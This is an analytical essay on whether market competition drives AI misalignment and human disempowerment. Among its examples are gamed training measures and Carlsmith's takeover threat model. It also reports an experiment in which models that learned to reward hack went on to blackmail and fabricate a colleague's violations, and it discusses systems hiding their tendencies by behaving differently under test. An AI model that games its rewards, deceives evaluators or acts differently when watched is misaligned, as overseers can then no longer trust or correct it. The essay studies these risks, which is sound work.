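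Shulman's argument also concerns the disadvantage of having humane goals, not the difficulty of building AI that reliably pursues them. A company might lose almost nothing by paying dividends, yet need years of extra research to make sure that its AI will go on paying them. Christiano recognises this difficulty as one of the few advantages he can see for power-seeking companies, since a corporation that maximises widgets may be easier to build than one over which shareholders keep meaningful control.

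### War and insecure property

The slow decline in the table assumes that richer owners leave poorer owners' property alone. Christiano concedes that competition could cause serious harm in two ways if they don't. The first is a space race with insecure property rights, in which each side has to grab resources before someone else does. The second is a war between blocs that save at different rates. A bloc that spends more on its people grows more slowly, and a faster-growing neighbour might eventually be strong enough to take what it has. Christiano thinks losses from war are typically much larger than losses from saving less.

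Neither case requires an AI that disobeys its owner. Each bloc's systems could faithfully serve that bloc and still fight a war that leaves both blocs worse off. Christiano responds by asking what treaties people, or aligned machines acting for them, would try to arrange. He adds that the differences between Critch's versions, such as whether banks automate or disappear, hardly affect the chance of such a war.

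Critch tells a war story in which two countries set up automatic systems to detect an attack and retaliate with full force. One system malfunctions and everyone dies. A commenter adapted the story so that the AI systems are loyal but leaders overestimate them. The systems recommend hair-trigger threats because they wrongly predict that these will keep the peace. Shulman doubted that leaders would irreversibly hand over so much to such incompetent systems, and he expected any AI trusted with nuclear weapons to be better at forecasting the danger. The commenter replied that leaders might assume a system that excels at other tasks is also good at this one.

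The AI systems in the adapted story are intent-aligned, and they count as misaligned only if the word also covers honest mistakes.

### Why the systems would be misaligned

If Kosoy and Christiano are right, the production web could develop as Critch describes only if some of its AI systems acted against the people they were supposed to serve. This is a strong objection to using the story to show that competition would destroy us even if every AI were aligned with its owner. But the objection depends on the owners dying too. If the owners instead lived comfortably on protected estates while people without shares lost their farmland and water, every AI could be serving its owner faithfully.

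The objection also doesn't explain why the systems in the original story are misaligned. Suppose two steel companies are choosing management software, and a carefully tested version would take another year. Each board would wait if the other did, but neither wants to fall a year behind, so both install the untested version, which turns out to optimize only for output. The disaster requires misaligned software, and the companies are running it because they were competing. But a monopoly could install the same software because its engineers believed it was safe, and Critch's story is compatible with either explanation.

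The critics themselves think competition and markets contribute to the risk from misaligned AI. Shulman wrote that competitive pressure is the main reason people would give poorly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. Christiano expects many customers to be fairly happy with misaligned systems that seem to do a good job and pass the best available audits, so commercial incentives may not produce a safe level of alignment. Kosoy noted that aligned AI might have to compete with unaligned AI already in use, in which case making it safe must not make it less capable. She suspects that alignment with no loss of capability is impossible, and that aligned systems would need a significant head start.

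## The case that failed coordination lowers alignment

Critch agreed to call the companies in his production web misaligned, although he would have said "imperfectly aligned". He disagreed with Christiano and Kosoy about how the companies became misaligned. They see a fault in the AI systems, which better engineering could remove. Critch thinks boards could give up alignment a little at a time, because no board can keep it and still compete with rivals that don't.

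### An automated chief executive

Critch imagines a company with an automated chief executive. The system is good but not perfect at judging what the board wants, so the board meets with it regularly to correct it. These reviews work but take time, and the board comes to blame them for slowing the company down. It tells the system more and more often to act without them. The system may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board replies that "done is better than perfect" and tells it to go ahead.

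Other boards are doing the same, and each wishes the rest would stop. Suppose regular reviews cost a company nothing if its rivals hold them too, but 5% of its sales if they don't. Once a board expects its rivals to cut their reviews, it cuts its own. If they all do this, no company gains sales and every board has a system it trusts less. An agreement to keep the reviews would leave them all better off, but Critch doubts they would reach one. He mentions competition law as an obstacle, presumably because it restricts deals between rivals.

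In this scenario, the system obeys the order to go faster, is honest about the consequences, and never rebels. But it now makes many decisions alone, and on those it does what the board wants less reliably than before.

Christiano replied that such a system was misaligned all along. If an assistant takes your belongings and returns them only when you check on it every day, the daily checks don't make it trustworthy. He thinks a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent is a system that keeps its owner happy from day to day while drifting away from what the owner really wants. His reply is strongest against the ending of Critch's story, where people die and the systems understand why, and weaker against a system that misjudges some trade-offs when nobody is there to correct it.

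One commenter suggested that Christiano and Critch might be imagining very different reviews. If one team can complete a review in a couple of days, the system is only slightly misaligned, and boards drop the review only because their rivals move even faster. But if a review takes a large share of the human effort that went into training the system, the system was never close to aligned. The commenter guessed that Christiano expects reviews to become much harder as AI improves, while Critch expects them to stay fairly easy but become uncompetitive.

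The best remedy depends on how long a review takes. A regulator could require every company to hold a two-day review, and each would lose little if all of them complied. If reviews take many months, companies would have strong reasons to evade the rule, and research that makes alignment less burdensome would probably do more good. Neither Christiano nor Critch estimated how long a review would take.

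### Alignment as a quantity

Critch complained that Christiano used "aligned" as a yes-or-no property. He prefers to treat it as a quantity, because researchers are more likely to find ways to increase it than ways to guarantee perfection. He also thinks it is unsafe to round a number close to 1 up to 1, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ rather than 1.

To apply this to the chief executive, suppose each decision preserves 99.99% of the remaining alignment. After 7,000 decisions, about half is gone, assuming that the losses compound and later decisions never make up for earlier ones.

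If the number is instead the chance that a decision is safe, the result is the chance of making a million decisions without an error. Multiplying the chances is valid only if the errors are independent, and the result is alarming only if one error is enough to cause disaster. Copies of the same model may not fail independently. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the model has a fatal flaw shared by every copy, the chance that a million copies are all sound is still 0.9999.

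Both versions also assume that nobody corrects anything along the way. The table shows what happens in the first version if the board holds reviews that restore the system to full alignment.

| Decisions between reviews | Alignment just before the next review |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% |
| 1,000,000 | practically zero |

A small error in each decision does little harm when reviews are frequent, but the same error is ruinous when they are rare. Competition could therefore lower alignment by removing corrections, without anyone building a worse system. Real reviews would miss some problems, and a real system might not drift in one direction, so the table illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict how fast alignment would fall.

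A system close enough to perfect might also correct itself until it was fully aligned. Critch doubts that many systems would start close enough, or that we could define "close enough" without considering how other parties bargain.

Christiano was willing to treat alignment as a matter of degree, and thought even a single scale was too simple. But he said this didn't fix the production web story, because its systems would score very badly on any such scale.

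### Processes that outlast their participants

The loss of reviews fits Critch's idea of a robust agent-agnostic process, since it hardly matters which board gives in first. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised Critch on the idea, explains "agent-agnostic" in terms of roles. In his account, asking whether a market has monopolies, unions or captured regulators is more useful for understanding such a process than asking what a particular firm will do.

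In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch attributes the robustness to a control loop, which is feedback that puts the process back on course when something disturbs it. In the example of the chief executive, the feedback comes from customers. If one board restores its reviews, the company slows down and loses customers to faster rivals. The board then either drops the reviews again or runs a smaller company, and most of the industry continues without reviews.

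In a second version of Critch's story about automatic retaliation, people make the final decision. Each country's officials monitor a detection system, under public orders to destroy the enemy if the system reports an attack. One system malfunctions and falsely reports an attack, and everyone dies, as in the automatic version. Putting people in charge doesn't help, because both countries still rely on threats of total retaliation. A more reliable detector would help, and Critch accepts that one could also call the war an accident.

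Critch argues that it can be easier to change a whole group's plan than one member's behaviour. To keep one person away from a restaurant, for example, you might do better to persuade all of their friends to eat elsewhere. Similarly, a rule that binds every company may be easier to sustain than one board's promise to be careful. Critch also thinks some of these processes are good, and he supports a proposal for market-like competition to find better ways of regulating AI.

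We can't tell from the concept which industries contain a harmful process. Critch cites policy research that found companies have sometimes raced towards higher safety standards, and that competition is likely to work differently across industries. If customers punish companies for mistakes made without review, the same feedback could push boards to hold more reviews.

### The early phase of competition

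Christiano argued that keeping human values puts owners at only a very small disadvantage, so those who do it lose ground very slowly. Critch agreed that the disadvantage is tiny in the long run, but he worried about the early phase, when several powers have advanced AI and a temporary lead could let one of them threaten another.

He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. A group within the first begins to favour efficiency over those values, but too subtly for leaders on either side to notice and agree on a response. The group makes its culture more productive, and the second culture starts to feel threatened. By then the first culture's leaders can't suppress the group, so the second culture allows a similar group of its own. The AI systems are loyal to these groups throughout.

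Christiano's estimate concerned the income people spend on themselves, but keeping people involved in decisions could slow growth much more. Suppose reviews reduce a company's growth rate by a quarter. When its rivals have grown 10,000-fold, it has grown only 1,000-fold, so it is a tenth of its original size relative to them. But a system that rarely needed correction would avoid most of this loss, so how well engineers can align AI still matters a great deal.

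Christiano asked why the efficient group should win, since people who care about human flourishing can also invest for the future. Critch answered that rivals seeking influence would copy the group or invest in it, and that such groups could cooperate easily because they share a simple goal. Christiano found this unconvincing because an American widget maker that gives its methods to Chinese competitors loses business, so the market selects against that kind of cooperation. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if it benefited both. But companies loyal to their owners would also make that agreement, so such deals don't explain why disloyal companies would win.

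In 2021, Critch personally estimated at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would race to the bottom on control of AI and cause human extinction this century. He estimated at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single power.

### Societies that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extend this kind of argument to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They use "alignment" to mean how well any system, whether an AI or an institution, satisfies what people want. They think economies, states and cultures are fairly well aligned today, partly because people act deliberately to keep them so, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. In a later post, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit attributes most of this alignment to how useful people are to these systems. He expects the systems to serve people less well if AI makes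 human thinking unnecessary.

People can buy coffee because they earn money and because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn it too. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the United States economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to labour for more than a century. If AI replaces most workers, people lose their main source of income, and companies have less reason to produce what people want. In the milder version, people live comfortably on investments or benefits but have little say over what the economy does. In the worse version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy.

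States also depend on people to pay taxes, fight and staff their offices. Governments funded by oil revenue can be less responsive to their citizens, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies might be too. Soldiers and police officers can refuse a ruler's orders, and replacing them with obedient machines would remove this check.

Similar limits apply to culture. An ideology that destroys its followers eventually has no one left to spread it, but AI systems could keep spreading it. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. News stories and posts about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in models from other companies. The harm has been small, but the case shows how a pattern can spread partly because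 AI systems reproduce it easily.

These three systems may not keep one another in check, because using one to correct another can make people more dependent on the first. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. This solves the economic problem, but citizens who used to fund the state now depend on it, so it becomes even more important to them that the state continues to serve their interests.

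Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, the state and culture can become misaligned with human interests without AI systems scheming or seizing power, because people have their own reasons to act in ways that cause this. AI companies oppose some regulations to protect their future profits. States compete to develop AI for economic and military advantage, and some people who have close relationships with AI systems try to reduce the stigma attached to them. These incentives get stronger as AI improves. They also act on the economy, the state and culture separately, so protecting one doesn't remove the pressure on the other two.

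Kulveit and colleagues say that society can drift away from human interests even while each AI system follows the goals people gave it. A tax office's AI may do exactly what the office asks, even if the office no longer answers to citizens. By their definition, the office is misaligned, but its AI is still aligned with its user. Critch, by contrast, claims that the chief executive's own decisions become less aligned as reviews disappear.

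Two papers from 2026 describe how failed coordination could lower alignment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, suggests that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If a team's work reflects human values less well but is cheaper or better, competition could spread it. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, expects institutions to treat human deliberation as an expensive bottleneck and cut it. People then lose the ability to deliberate well, which makes the decision harder to reverse. The board that drops its reviews could have trouble restoring them for the same reason. Both papers describe a plausible sequence of events, but neither shows how strong the competitive pressure would be.

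### Could it happen with aligned AI?

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, replies that the convincing versions of the argument either depend on misaligned AI or leave a few people with most of the power. Even if wages disappear, some people will own capital, and aligned AI can invest it for them. He accepts that ordinary citizens could lose their influence but, like Shulman, expects truthful AI advisers to help the few people running the leading countries and AI companies keep theirs. He thinks everyone could lose power despite aligned AI, but guesses this is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

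Kulveit answered that people can keep formal power after they have lost real power. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has little say over how much it collects or how it spends the money. Kulveit expects a government's AI to serve the government as an institution, so ministers could end up approving decisions they don't really make. If the AI served the president personally instead, the country would be moving towards a dictatorship, and he expects citizens and the state to resist that.

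Another commenter pointed out that people noticed British kings losing power. Parliament's side executed Charles I and overthrew James II, and later kings gave up powers with those examples in mind. On this reading, the history looks more like an open struggle for control than a gradual loss of influence. The objection weakens the analogy, but it doesn't show that AI would need violence to achieve the same result.

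One of the paper's defenders argued that leaders might see the danger and accept it. They could agree to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and then let their AI do as it pleased. If enough leaders took such deals, others would have to follow to keep up. The AI can be intent-aligned under such a deal, because it does what its owner chose. Cooperation could also fail because there is no obviously correct way to divide the gains. Most of the critics' case depends on powerful people wanting to keep their power, so it would be much weaker if they cared mainly about the near future.

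A sceptical reader asked for a concrete story in which every step is plausible and nobody ends up in charge. If a country were starving while it built golden statues to its AI systems, why wouldn't a politician win an election by promising to stop? Davidson tried to write such a story himself. It has about 20 leading AI companies, several competing blocs and hundreds of firms adapting AI for customers. In the story, people choose AI systems that flatter them and play down long-term risks. Those who want the truth use AI less and start fewer companies, so their share of resources shrinks. Davidson found the story more convincing than he had expected, but the AI in it is somewhat misaligned and sometimes pursues its own preferences. He also doubts that this middling level of alignment would last, because people would use millions of AI systems to improve it.

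Organised resistance gets little attention in these stories. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it down. He expects people to interpret what is happening, form movements and fight over it, as they have over earlier technologies. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, and argue that AI could make protest ineffective and coordination harder, but they don't show that this would happen before people had a chance to act.

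People's ability to act depends partly on how well their institutions work now. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2026 reply, questions the premise that these institutions are aligned enough to notice and correct their own failures. If they aren't, people may have less chance to respond than Davidson expects. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose influence and also permanently lose every realistic way to restore it. A company that drops its reviews has lost influence, but the loss is permanent only if the board can no longer bring the reviews back.

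## The case that misalignment needs no competition

Hendrycks's imaginary company OpenMind avoids selfish AI because its researchers are trustworthy and it has no serious rivals. This assumes that the researchers know how to give an AI system the goals they intend. Suppose they don't, but have unlimited time to train and test the system. They train it by rewarding what it does, and they can't directly see what it is trying to do. If they would still produce misaligned AI, then misalignment does not need competition, although competition could make it more common or harder to correct.

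### How training can produce the wrong goal

Carlsmith's 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, describes two technical sources of misalignment. One is goal misspecification, in which developers reward an imperfect measure of what they want. In one case, developers rewarded a system for hitting green blocks along the course of a boat race, and it learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks. In another, people rated a system's attempts to grasp an object, and it learned to move its hand so that it only appeared to them to be grasping the object.

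Developers can usually fix such faults in weak systems. Carlsmith expects this to get harder, because an advanced system is useful largely for finding solutions that people wouldn't think of. The same ability makes it difficult to foresee how the system will satisfy the measure without doing what its developers wanted.

The other source, goal misgeneralisation, remains even if the measure is perfect. If a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze, "find the exit" and "find the green arrow" earn the same reward, so training can't tell the two goals apart. As in the coin experiment, observers can see which goal the system learned only when someone moves the arrow away from the exit.

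Carlsmith argues that training might favour the unintended goal because it may be simpler to learn or give quicker feedback. A system with an entirely different goal might also behave well because passing its tests leads to deployment and more influence. But the systems that perform best may be those that care about the developers' criteria for their own sake. Developers might also find inputs that expose a bad goal, or learn to read goals from a system's internal workings. Carlsmith considers how often the problem will arise an open empirical question.

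Training is a form of selection because it keeps whatever scores well, but it happens inside one laboratory and would continue if every rival closed. A simulation by Ackley and Littman shows how selection can go wrong without a market. Trees protected simulated creatures from predators, and the creatures evolved such a strong attraction to trees that, once past reproductive age, they starved rather than leave.

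### The view that no developer could succeed today

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take a much stronger view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that no team using anything like modern methods could build a superintelligence without causing a catastrophe (*Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, on the book's website). The research leadership of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

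Their main analogy is human evolution. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares pointed out that a taste for sugar and fat led our ancestors to eat healthily, but led people away from healthy eating once they had invented fast food. He expects the helpfulness of today's AI to break down in a similar way as the technology advances.

A forum post, *selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, objects that training a model for a particular task is more like breeding animals than like natural selection. The objection is serious because breeders have a purpose and can reject animals with traits they don't want. Developers can likewise select against the behaviour they fear, whereas evolution had no goal of making people care about spreading their genes.

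But breeders can only reject traits they notice. Carlsmith recounts how the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to limit how fast digital organisms copied themselves. After each mutation, his program measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop copying while it lasted. When Ofria randomised the test's inputs, they evolved to speed up only some of the time, so some fast copiers passed the test. This happened even though Ofria had no commercial rival. However, his organisms gained a large advantage from copying quickly outside the test, and an AI developer who controls all of the rewards need not create such an advantage.

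Yudkowsky and Soares also believe competition rewards companies for cutting corners. They cite Boeing, which remains an industry giant after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. But they treat this as an additional problem. They expect today's companies would fail to follow a safe way to build superintelligence even if one existed.

Their claim is limited to modern methods, so competition still has an important role even if they are right. A company without rivals could wait decades for better methods, but one in a race would lose much more by waiting. Competition may therefore determine whether anyone builds superintelligence before they know how to do it safely.

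### Technical difficulty and the incentive to deploy

Carlsmith is less certain that alignment will fail. His report is about AI systems that can outperform the best humans at important tasks, make plans, and understand how power would help them. He breaks the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability |
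|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
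| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He stresses that all of these numbers are unstable.

Carlsmith's main reason for Premise 2 is that systems which plan would be useful, and a monopolist would want them too. He compares the temptation to build them to the temptation to own a group of chimpanzees that are cleverer than people and work for food and entertainment. Some uses of the chimpanzees involve rivals, such as winning an election or a war. But even if no rival had such systems, OpenMind would still want them for uses like designing a vaccine in a pandemic.

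Premise 3 is mainly about technical difficulty, though it also depends on what people are willing to deploy. Carlsmith gives it 40% if incentives are strong, and 35% in a shorter version of the argument that leaves incentives open. These figures and his 80% for strong incentives imply about 15% if incentives are weak (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 15% = 35%). His reason for the lower figure is that fewer misaligned systems would then look attractive to deploy, not that alignment would be easier.

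Rivalry matters most in premise 4. Carlsmith expects some less responsible developers to deploy risky systems, which would pressure the others to do the same or fall behind. Removing rivals should therefore reduce his estimate of the danger considerably, but leave most of the technical problem in place. He also disagrees with Critch about which problem deserves priority. He would feel substantially better if researchers could align AI with its designers, even with many developers and AI systems still interacting.

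### An experiment with reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning the reward for a task without really doing it. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that models which learned to reward hack on coding tasks became misaligned in other ways, including by sabotaging safety research. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises those results and reproduces the central finding with a different model.

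The researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model that Meta makes freely available, on 103 programming problems whose tests they had altered to be incorrect. The model could pass by ending the program before any test ran, or by writing the expected outputs directly into its code. Its instructions hinted at these tricks. For comparison, they trained models on a version with the loopholes closed. They ran the training five times in each condition because results can vary between runs.

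Jose and Stastny then averaged ten measures of misalignment. Eight came from conversations in which another AI system probed the model for harmful or deceptive behaviour, using 101 scenarios. The remaining two came from tests with 100 trials each:

- The model learns that a company is about to commission a system that can detect misalignment, and it has information that it could use for blackmail to stop this.
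- The model works as a trading assistant whose role will expand if one more human portfolio manager gets into trouble with regulators, and it can fabricate the violation.

Misalignment rose as the models began to cheat on the programming problems, and by the end they cheated almost every time. It did not rise in runs where the models never learned to cheat. Training had rewarded the models for passing tests, but never for blackmail or framing a colleague.

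In another condition, the instructions added that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. These models also learned to cheat, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never cheated. This resembles the maze example, because the models learned different lessons from the same rewarded behaviour, depending on how the instructions framed it.

Before the programming stage, Jose and Stastny also trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find and fix vulnerabilities. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs for the others. Jose and Stastny suspect that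 the documents strengthened the model's association between cheating and bad behaviour. Some of the difference was present before the programming stage, because the documents alone made the model do worse on the blackmail test. A significant difference remains when that test is excluded.

A developer who relied on this model's statements about reward hacking would have thought the precaution had worked. More time would have helped only if the developer had thought to test the model after the next stage of training.

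The experiment used one model and one set of tasks, and the hints made cheating easier to learn. The evidence that adding a reassuring instruction helps is also mixed. Jose and Stastny report that researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit in the models they tested. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide this kind of misalignment, so a model may look safe until a cue in its context triggers the behavior.

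### Why flaws exist and why they remain

Someone who blames competition could point out that the models trained with the loopholes closed did not become more misaligned, so the misalignment began with a faulty training environment. Jose and Stastny built the faults in deliberately, but a hurried company could leave similar ones in by accident. Carlsmith agrees that time spent on alignment slows the development of more capable systems, which gives a company in a race a reason to spend less time on it. This reasoning is sound, but it doesn't show how companies actually behave.

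The natural reply is that haste explains why a company didn't fix a flaw, not why the flaw was there. Suppose a new training environment has 20 loopholes. Reviewers can recognise 16 of them, and each week they find half of those 16 that are still left, but they can't recognise the other four at all.

| Weeks of review | Recognisable loopholes left | Unrecognisable loopholes left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
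| 0 | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 4 | 4.02 |

A company that stops after one week has nearly three times as many loopholes as one that continues for ten. Competition could explain that difference, but not the four loopholes that reviewers can't recognise. If reviewers could recognise all 20, more time would remove almost every loophole, and the structural explanation would cover most of what matters in practice. Carlsmith's argument suggests that the unrecognisable share will grow as systems become better than their reviewers at the tasks being reviewed.

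Even with every loophole closed, a system could still have learned the wrong goal. A patient developer could move the green arrow around, but would also have to find every other feature that happens to accompany success in training. The difference between training and deployment is especially hard to remove, because a deployed system has more influence over the world. A sufficiently sophisticated system might recognise that difference and act on it.

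Jose and Stastny presume that cheating on programming tests could lead to blackmail because the model had already learned from its training text to associate reward hacking with broader misbehaviour. Haste does not explain that association, and a monopoly that trained its model on similar text could get the same result.

### What a test would require

To find out how much misalignment would remain without competition, we would need a developer that has no rivals and expects none. It would also need to have no other reason to hurry, such as ambitious managers or patients waiting for a cure. We would then compare its systems with equally capable ones from competing developers. We would need several developers of each kind, because any one of them could be lucky.

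The developer would also need methods similar to ours, which may be impossible to arrange fairly. If Hendrycks is right that competition helped opaque methods displace transparent ones, a world that never had competition might build AI quite differently. Giving its developer our methods would introduce some of the effects of competition. But if the developer used its own methods, it would be hard to tell whether any improvement came from patience or from the methods.

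Nobody can observe AI development in a world without competition. The leading AI companies all have rivals, and a government with a national monopoly would still worry about other governments. Even Jose and Stastny, who were not selling a product, started from a model that Meta had built in a competitive market.

A company could run a smaller test: have several teams build the same training environment under different deadlines, count the loopholes each team left, and measure the misalignment of the resulting models. This would help show how much haste adds to misalignment in present systems, but not how dangerous the remaining flaws would be in a system more capable than the people testing it.

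## Does selection favour selfish AI or helpful AI?

Faulty training can produce a deceptive agent whether or not a laboratory has rivals. Whether such agents become common depends on which systems people copy. Hendrycks expects competition to spread selfish systems. Maarten Boudry, who writes about biological and cultural evolution, and the philosopher Simon Friederich disagree with him in *The Selfish Machine*. They accept that selection acts on AI, but they expect it to favour helpful systems as long as people do the selecting.

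### Breeding by people

Boudry and Friederich mainly compare AI to dogs, which meet the same conditions for selection. Yet most dogs are gentle with people, because breeders stopped aggressive dogs from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich conclude that selfishness comes from blind selection, where nobody chooses which individuals reproduce, and not from selection in general.

Biologists call an animal domesticated when people control its reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since many roam freely and choose their own mates. AI systems are still domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop and release. Developers also select against behaviour they dislike. If a chatbot encourages suicide or urges a journalist to leave his wife, the company hurries to correct it. Some models have become so cautious that customers complain they are boring.

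Boudry doesn't think fierce competition changes this. Airlines compete hard, but flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety above all. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline. Nuclear power also became safer, although people had feared that competing operators would cut corners. Boudry applies the same reasoning to rival governments. A hostile state might want robots that kill whomever it chooses, but it wouldn't want robots that turn on the state.

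Boudry does agree with Hendrycks that if superintelligent AIs ever competed in an environment where the most ruthless survived and reproduced, they could well come to seek dominance and resist being switched off. He cites a thought experiment by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which an army fills a huge walled park with robots that fight for control of a factory. The winners use it to make more robots like themselves. People built the park, but they no longer choose which robots reproduce. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry still describes natural selection as a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, whether made of carbon or silicon.

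### Buyers under pressure

Hendrycks's paper already contained an answer to Boudry and Friederich's later reply. He expects companies and governments to adopt the most effective agents they can get, because they have rivals to beat. He accepts that there are economic incentives to make AI safer, but thinks the desire for performance outweighs them. A manager who prefers a gentler, less effective agent will lose business to one who doesn't. If so, it makes little difference that people choose the agents, because competition determines which ones they choose.

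This answer works only where selfish agents are also the most effective for their owners. Owners have good reason to keep an agent that harms only outsiders, but they have reason to replace one that harms them. Similarly, breeders made some dogs aggressive towards other animals but not towards their owners.

Boudry's examples also depend on who suffers the harm and how easily it can be hidden. An airline's own customers die when its planes crash, and it can't easily hide a crash. When an AI agent quietly deceives a regulator, the people harmed aren't its customers, and the deception is easier to hide. Boudry gives public fear much of the credit for nuclear power's safety, though he thinks the resulting regulations have become excessive. That is evidence that public pressure can make an industry safe, but not that competition for customers would do so alone.

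A stronger argument in Hendrycks's paper is that selection can fail to remove traits that breeders can't see. Societies have punished aggression and deception for thousands of generations, yet both survive. Hendrycks cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who observed that people with predatory tendencies usually hold back when they would face punishment, and then pass those tendencies on to their children. An advanced AI could be much better than a dog at hiding such tendencies, and might survive selection as Ofria's digital organisms did, by changing its behaviour during tests.

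Hendrycks also tells a story about a dog in Paris in 1908 that saved a child from drowning in the Seine and was rewarded with a steak. After it rescued several more children, people realised it was pushing them into the river first. The dog was thoroughly domesticated, but its reward depended on what people saw.

The economist Tyler Cowen, who asked for a formal model on Marginal Revolution, was unimpressed by such stories and wondered how often they happen. One assumption he wanted in the model is that people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least in the early days. He doubts that most of us want ruthless assistants, since he doesn't look for ruthlessness when he hires people. He allows that finance might be different.

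Cowen also assumes that people can use contracts to give AIs incentives, much as employers do with workers they can't watch all day. If the AI doesn't mind risk, he suggests, a well-designed contract might get the best possible work from it. If the AI dislikes risk, it will do somewhat less than people would like. If it does no work at all, people may stop investing in it, and selection would then remove it.

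Both assumptions should be in a model, but neither guarantees that selection will favour helpful AI. People can be pleased by things that are bad for them. Hendrycks mentions companies that copied TikTok and now push addictive short videos to their users. Similarly, under a contract, an employer can reward only what it can measure. Cowen accepts that it is unclear what evolving to please us would mean over time.

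### A model in which helping people can pay

Lo and Zhao, in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (draft of 18 November 2026), build a model in which people can reward helpful AI. They divide AI systems into lineages, such as the successive versions of a model family. Each lineage consists of many instances, each a fixed amount of computing power. The model runs in cycles of training and deployment, and each cycle lasts between three months and a year.

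In every cycle, an instance either provides a service to people, such as maintaining infrastructure, or spends all its resources on making more copies. Providing the service uses up some of its resources. Lo and Zhao call the first action "aligned" and the second "self-directed". A lineage's policy is the share of its instances that take the aligned action, and later versions inherit that policy. Over time, the lineage whose policy gives the fastest long-run growth outnumbers the others.

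Helping people spreads among AIs only if people favour the lineages that help over those that don't. Prosperous people can support more AI, but this also benefits lineages that put no resources into helping them.

People get a chance to do this when something goes wrong. Instances in the same lineage share software and infrastructure, so a single failure can hit all of them at once. Afterwards, people can choose which instances to restore. The model needs seven quantities to describe this:

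- p is the probability that such a shock hits in any one cycle.
- c is the alignment cost, meaning the fraction of its normal output that an instance gives up by helping people.
- s is the targeting accuracy. People support an instance that helped them with probability s, and one that didn't with probability 1 − s. At 0.5 they treat all instances alike, and at 1 they never make a mistake.
- r = 2s − 1 is the difference between those two probabilities.
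- B is the reward people give in normal times, as a fraction of an instance's normal output.
- hH is the number of successors an instance gains after a shock if people restore it.
- hA is the number of successors it has after a shock without human help.

Output here means the number of new instances that one instance can pay for in a normal cycle.

Selection favours full alignment if rB ≥ c, where c is the cost of helping. In a normal cycle, an aligned instance receives sB on average and a self-directed one receives (1 − s)B, a difference of rB. If this difference covers c, the aligned instance does at least as well even without a shock. After a shock, people are also more likely to restore the aligned instance than the self-directed one.

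This condition resembles Hamilton's rule in biology, under which an animal's sacrifice for a relative spreads if the relative's benefit, multiplied by how closely the two are related, exceeds the animal's own loss. Hendrycks doesn't expect kinship to make AIs help people, but in this model accurate rewards take the place of kinship.

If the reward is too small to cover the cost, selection can still favour a mixture of aligned and self-directed instances. The best aligned share is:

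f* = p(1 + (1 − s)B)/(c − rB) − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(hA/hH)/r

If the result is below 0 or above 1, the share is 0 or 1. Lo and Zhao name the three terms:

- The hedge is the value of helping people as insurance against a shock. It grows if shocks are more common or helping is cheaper.
- Leakage is the loss of incentive when people restore instances that didn't help them.
- Substitution is the loss of incentive when a lineage can restore itself.

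### A worked example

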